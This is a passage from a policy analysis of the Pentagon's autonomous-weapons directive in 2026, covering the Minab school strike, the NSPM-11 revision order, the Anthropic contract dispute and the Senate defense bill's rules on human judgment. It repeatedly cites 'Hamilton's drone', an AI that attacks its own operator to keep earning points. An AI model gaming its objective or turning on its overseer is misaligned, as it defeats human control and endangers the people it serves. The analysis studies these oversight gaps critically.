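The directive's protections for operators don't help much either. It defines an operator as someone who operates "a platform or weapon system", which covers the sailors who launched the missiles but may not cover the officers at Central Command who set the coordinates. A clearer display aboard the ship could have shown the sailors that the missile was ready and on course, but not that its target was a school.

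A Defense Department official told NOTUS that operators and their chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether a tool presents stale records as current. The directive doesn't require that test either for software that isn't part of a weapon. The Senate's 2026 defense bill would cover some uses of AI in planning attacks, regardless of which weapon carries them out.

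### The case for a narrow reading

The strongest textual support for a narrow reading is the directive's definition of failure. The first part of that definition covers a "degradation or loss of intended functionality", and a weapon can't lose an ability it never had. Hamilton's drone, for example, never had the ability to comply with a refusal when doing so would lose it points.

The second part covers an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". In ordinary English, someone who is unable to swim or ride can do neither. On that reading, a weapon that performs exactly as designed has not failed, even if its design is bad.

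The list of causes also omits a wrong objective and a wrong target description, though it includes coding errors, jamming, spoofing and cyberattacks. The rule that AI must be tested against its "design requirements" assumes that those requirements are right.

### The case for a broad reading

The directive's list of causes is not exhaustive, and two of its items, human error and unanticipated situations, are broad. Writing a bad reward, or leaving a school on a target list for seven years, is a human error. A drilling truck in the valley is an unanticipated situation. The phrase "intended or designed" can also support the broader reading, since the drafters would hardly have needed both words if they meant the same thing.

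A better argument rests on the directive's definition of minimizing failure, which "means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels". A service that the directive requires to minimize failures therefore has to reduce unintended engagements, and the definition makes no exception for those in which every part worked.

Even if this sentence only sets how far the services must go and doesn't change which events count as failures, other clauses also focus on the result rather than the cause. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees testing standards "with particular attention to the risk of unintended engagements". The services must monitor every covered weapon for changes that require more testing, to be confident it will "continue to avoid unintended engagements".

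The broad reading is more convincing as an interpretation of the text. It also fits the purpose of the policy, since a driver killed by a working drone is no better off than one killed by a broken drone. But a general duty to reduce unintended engagements is only as good as the checks that carry it out, and those apply unevenly:

| Provision | Hamilton's drone | The school strike |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an unintended engagement | Clearly met | Met if intention includes what the building was |
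| Definition of failure | Met on the broad reading | Doubtful for the missile; the human error was in the list |
| Analysis of emergent behavior | Applies and fits well | No help, because the missile did nothing unexpected |
| AI robust to its design requirements | Catches the error only if the requirements include obeying the operator | Doesn't reach planning software |
| Limits on time and area | Little help if the operator is inside the area | No help, because the missiles hit the chosen place |
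| Check on risks to non-targets | Applies only if the drone needs senior review | Doesn't apply, because the missile is exempt |
| Monitoring of data inputs | Applies only if the drone needs senior review | The right subject, but doesn't apply |
| Rapid reprogramming | Lets engineers retrain the drone with a new objective | No help, because the missile's software was not at fault |
| Appropriate care by commanders | Little help if nobody knows how the points work | Applies, with no rule on checking old data |

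The check on risks to non-targets is the one most clearly aimed at specification errors. It directs officials to the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic", where a wrong objective or description would be. They must also consider how forces plan to use the weapon, so they could ask where its target data come from and how old they are. But officials must consider these things only for weapons that need senior review, and a missile that flies to coordinates a person has chosen does not need that review.

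The rule on monitoring data inputs has the same limit, so it would not have caught a record that nobody updated. The general monitoring rule does mention changes in the environment, and a base becoming a school is one. But that rule's remedy is more testing, which would have confirmed that Tomahawks hit their coordinates without revealing that the record was out of date.

Reprogramming and monitoring also tend to work after something has gone wrong. If Hamilton's drone attacked its operator in a simulator, engineers could change how it scored points before anyone got hurt. In the field, the first sign of the error might be the operator's death. Sparing the school in Minab required someone to delete one entry from a target list, not to reprogram anything, and the directive has no provision on keeping target lists up to date.

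## The 2026 order to revise the directive and the Senate's bill

Three months after the strike in Minab, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive, which could fill gaps like this one. The order is a single sentence in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a White House memorandum on AI in national security that Trump signed on June 5. It gives the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update but doesn't specify any changes. It doesn't mention the strike or the accuracy of target data.

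### What the memorandum requires

The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy. That policy requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An official could cite the first requirement to shorten the senior review and the second to keep it as it is.

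The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its closest wording is a complaint that America's competitors use AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight".

The memorandum also orders an annual review of the directive, which must take account of how fast AI is changing. Only the AI requirement is new, because department rules already required the office in charge of a directive to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a policy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, however, describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

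The memorandum defines the four qualities it requires of AI:

- Reliability is the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives".
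- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action as needed.

A drone that attacks every vehicle matching a badly chosen radar signature could have the first three qualities. It performs as required, it does so in any weather, and its engineers have steered it toward the objective they were given. Controllability helps more against specification errors because it includes outcomes, and killing a well driller is a bad outcome even if the drone met its requirements. But the definition sets no time limit for the corrective action, so the drone would arguably still count as controllable if engineers fixed the signature a week after the attack.

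The memorandum's accountability section makes commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command" for avoiding censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for respecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. None of these obligations concerns an attack on the wrong target. The introduction to a Council on Foreign Relations commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz fairly describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. For unintended engagements, however, the relevant duties are still those in the directive and the law of war.

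The order of the deadlines is also awkward. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, so the revised directive was due a month before test methods it might cite.

### No published update by early December

The 90 days ended on September 3. The department does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, although the evidence is limited. On July 24, Tan still described the update as pending, but that was six weeks before the deadline. A December 2 news report on the Pentagon's planned command for autonomous warfare does not mention a new directive.

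The 2023 text remains the latest public version. The department could have issued an update without publishing it, but it published both earlier versions, and the law requires the Secretary to tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days.

A late update would not be surprising. The period from June 5 to September 3 contained about 62 working days, and the department's standard timetable for reissuing a directive allows 160. Even with a draft ready on the day Trump signed the memorandum, the standard process would have lasted until late January 2027.

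### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum followed a dispute over who may limit the military's use of AI. On January 9, Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association, the order implied that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints. NOTUS quotes a January memorandum in which Hegseth encouraged "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components".

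Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions", and a legal battle followed.

The administration's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary, this rule is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

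The argument for the rule is serious. A unit that loses a tool during an operation could lose lives, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. CSIS similarly argues that the military should own the software that coordinates its weapons, partly to insulate it from "CEO-level decisions".

The argument for letting a supplier keep such limits is that it may know more about its model's weaknesses than the buyer does. The Air Force complained to GAO that it couldn't see inside proprietary models, and a buyer in that position will struggle to judge whether to trust a model to choose targets. A supplier also can't rely on Directive 3000.09 as a lasting safeguard, because the department can rewrite it on its own.

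Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons if they pass the required tests and, unless exempt, the senior review. Hegseth's order applies to suppliers and does not remove those steps. If Anthropic had accepted the order, a weapon that used Claude to pick its own targets would still have had to complete them.

The order does affect who could object if the department skipped a step the directive requires. Because the directive isn't a statute, a use of AI could violate it and still be lawful. A supplier that had agreed to any lawful use would then have no contractual ground for refusing.

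Neither side's position would do much about specification errors. A ban on fully autonomous weapons keeps a person involved in the decision to attack, but that person may know only what the software shows. Claude was reportedly part of Maven, the targeting software involved in the Minab strike. Anthropic's limit would probably not have covered that use, because people approved the targets.

### CSIS's proposal to cover the software

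CSIS wants the revised directive to treat some software as a weapon in its own right. Its paper argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, but that the decision to attack is shifting to the software that directs these weapons. This software combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and selects which drone to send.

The war in Ukraine shows why militaries want such programs. According to CSIS, a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosives and a commander to decide on the attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and coordinates them with a battlefield management program called Delta. The nearest American equivalent is Maven, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made a program of record in March 2026. CSIS considers Maven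 better suited to intelligence and targeting than to directing thousands of drones.

To see the gap CSIS has in mind, suppose three unarmed drones send pictures of a valley to a program at headquarters. The program identifies one vehicle as a rocket launcher and sends its coordinates to a fourth drone, which flies there and explodes without anyone having approved the target. The fourth drone's makers could call it semi-autonomous because it only flew to the coordinates it received, and the program's makers could say it isn't a weapon because it fired nothing.

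A careful reader of the 2023 text would reject both claims. No operator selected the target, so the program and the drone together form an autonomous weapon. But the text doesn't say this explicitly, and separate offices might be responsible for the program and the drone.

CSIS would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", whether in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The program in the valley would qualify. It would then have to undergo realistic testing, and if it needed senior review, officials would have to examine its risks to non-targets. A tester could give it pictures of drilling trucks, or a record seven years out of date, and see whether it ordered an attack.

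The proposal is less clear about software whose recommendations a person must approve. Under the definition, such software is not an autonomous weapon, because it can't engage a target without the person. But CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include Maven as the military reportedly used it against Iran, and perhaps a program that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers. The department would need to choose between the definition and this broader description, and only the broader description would cover mistakes like the one in Minab. It would also have to rewrite the directive's exclusion for systems that are not weapons.

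The paper is mainly about speed and doesn't discuss specification errors by name. It warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and learning from each attack. Elsewhere, though, it says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, with its V2U. If that is right, the case for hurrying is weaker.

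One of its recommendations would still help with specification errors. CSIS wants the military to analyze missions systematically after they end to learn where an autonomous system fails. If analysts checked what each drone had hit, and not just whether it hit the coordinates, they could find a bad target description after the first wrong attack.

### Tan's proposal to tighten the categories

Tan thinks, in Just Security, that the existing definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. Tan's first priority is the term "specific target group", because the 2023 text doesn't specify how close together a group's members must stay or what happens when they separate.

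Some target groups cause no difficulty because they stay where the operator saw them. In June 2025, Ukraine sent small drones against aircraft parked at airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue on their own if they lost the radio signal. Tanks, however, may scatter while a swarm of drones is on its way. According to Tan, searching for them would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. If the swarm then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the first target was responsible.

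The department could settle this by stating when a selection expires. For example, it could require new instructions once a weapon has lost track of the group for a set number of minutes. Tan doesn't propose a number, and the right one would vary with the target, since ships move more slowly than trucks.

Such a rule would prevent one kind of specification error, in which an order to attack six particular tanks turns into an order to attack any tank nearby. A weapon designed to keep searching would count as autonomous, so officials would have to check its risks to non-targets before development unless the weapon was exempt. But the rule would not help when the operator's original choice was wrong. A building is a specific, fixed target, so even the tightest definition of a target group would have allowed the attack on the school.

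Tan's other priority, which overlaps with CSIS's, is for the department to clarify where "agentic warfare" systems fit in the directive's categories. The company Scale AI uses this term for AI systems that "plan, test, and execute" actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan's request is more modest than CSIS's proposal because it leaves open whether such software should count as a weapon. A revision could adopt both, which would cover more of the ways a missile can be given the wrong target.

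### Gallego and Horowitz on the risks of a quick revision

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a rapid update. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an allied government might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could therefore have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon had fielded hastily.

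This danger is greater for specification errors than it might seem. To exploit a software bug, an enemy usually has to get into the system. But if the enemy learned that an American drone mistakes drilling trucks for launchers, it would only have to draw the drone to a place where an ally's engineers were digging wells, and the drone would attack them without malfunctioning.

Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by June 26. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations" from AI. The last of these matters because the 2023 directive probably doesn't cover recommendation software. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office that took over from Replicator, had its own staff to analyze civilian harm. The following week, before the deadline, Gallego told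 NOTUS that Hegseth's office had not replied.

Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 text, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the text was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it fields. The military's interest in reliable weapons is a good reason to expect it to keep looking for faults. It is less reassuring about specification errors, which greater reliability doesn't prevent.

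Horowitz did think Congress could make a difference by passing legislation enshrining "the centrality of the human in making the decision about the use of force." Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) made a similar case to the armed services committees, arguing that the directive leaves its key phrase undefined and that the department can rewrite it without a vote. The group wanted a law giving service members final authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

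Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be outdated within six months. That is a good objection to writing technical test procedures into a statute, but a weaker one to the principle that a person should decide on the use of force. A law could also require testers to check a weapon against objects it shouldn't attack, whatever kind of software it used.

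### What the Senate committee's bill would do

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defense bill 18 to 9 on June 10 (Breaking Defense, 2026). Most of the bill's rules on autonomous weapons came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

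The bill would turn the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", language that resembles a provision O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, attribute to Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. In place of a definition of appropriate judgment, the bill lists features that the systems it covers must have:

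- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an operation
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic used to select targets
- compliance with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and department policy

The final law would make a substantial change if it required supervision of every autonomous weapon. The 2023 text allows some weapons that nobody can call back after launch, such as a loitering munition that searches for radars beyond the range of its radio. Requiring supervision and manual control might rule these out, unless "supervision" could mean a decision made before launch. The department has long argued that people can exercise judgment at that stage, and it would probably interpret the new law the same way.

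The records of target selection would help most after an attack. If they showed that a drone had matched a truck to its stored target signature, investigators would know that the signature was at fault, not the radar. Without the records, they might replace a working sensor and send the drone out again with the same signature.

According to NOTUS, the bill would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would cover software such as Maven even if the directive continued to exclude it. People did approve the target in Minab, but they did so within minutes and relied on an old record. The rule would have made a difference there only if that counted as too little judgment, which the bill does not specify.

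A separate clause prohibits using autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't cover choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to cover in her own bill.

### Testing and incident reports

The bill would write the senior review into law, so the department could no longer drop it by issuing a new directive. The bill would also set criteria for verification, validation and testing. The operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimize failures. This wording closely follows the directive's, so it also leaves unclear whether a weapon that follows a wrong rule has failed.

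The test office may struggle to take on more work. Hegseth cut its staff in 2025, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds. A legal requirement for thorough testing won't lead to more trials if the office lacks the staff to observe them.

The incident repository may be the most useful provision for specification errors. The department would have to collect data on system failures, "unintended behavior" and near misses. It would also have to report incidents and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress, in addition to the existing yearly reports on the weapons that officials have approved.

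The wording covers more than broken parts. If a weapon attacked a crane after correctly matching it to the target description, the attack would be hard to call a system failure, but it could count as unintended behavior. Near misses matter even more, because they reveal a mistake before anyone dies. If an operator noticed a crane on the screen and called off the attack, every other unit using the same weapon could learn of the mistake through the repository.

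The Army had evidence of this kind about Patriot from tests and exercises before the 2003 war but didn't fix the problem. A repository would make such evidence harder to overlook, though somebody would still have to act on it. The repository would also depend on operators recognizing near misses, and an operator who saw only a red symbol wouldn't know that one had happened.

Another section, by Kelly and Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the "maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". Hawley had raised the same concern about Patriot crews.

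### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House Armed Services Committee had approved a much less detailed version on June 5. It would instruct the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons and military AI and to consider many of the subjects in the Senate's bill, but would let the department decide most of the details.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) went onto the Senate calendar on June 15. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared a bill the full House had passed with one that only the Senate committee had approved, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet voted. Around the same time, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged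 lawmakers to include strong rules on military AI.

A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. It is probably the compromise between the two chambers, since it provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise bill. Congress had not passed it as of that date.

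The titles on procurement and research contain no section on human judgment over autonomous weapons. They cover related matters, including autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, and the availability of the operational test office's annual reports. The negotiators may have dropped the Senate's rules or put them in a later title.

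### Autonomous Warfare Command

Any new rules will apply to a military that is reorganizing around drones. On September 30, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate committee's bill had already proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

The team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command is called Project Agincourt. Vincent (2026) obtained the schedule its leaders issued on November 30 and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is due to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027.

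According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the Defense Department requested about $54 billion for the group in fiscal 2027, or 240 times as much.

The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems while "winning the cost exchange", meaning its weapons should cost less than what they destroy or force an enemy to use up. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying equipment and developing a career force. A full combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the project's leaders wrote that without legislation, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary".

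Directive 3000.09 would bind the new command like any other part of the department. However, the command might set requirements for a drone, buy it and train its operators. An advantage would be that operators who discovered that a drone confused cranes with launchers could tell the people who wrote its target description without going through another service. But the same organization, under pressure to field weapons quickly, could also write the target description, test the weapon against it and decide that the weapon was exempt from senior review.
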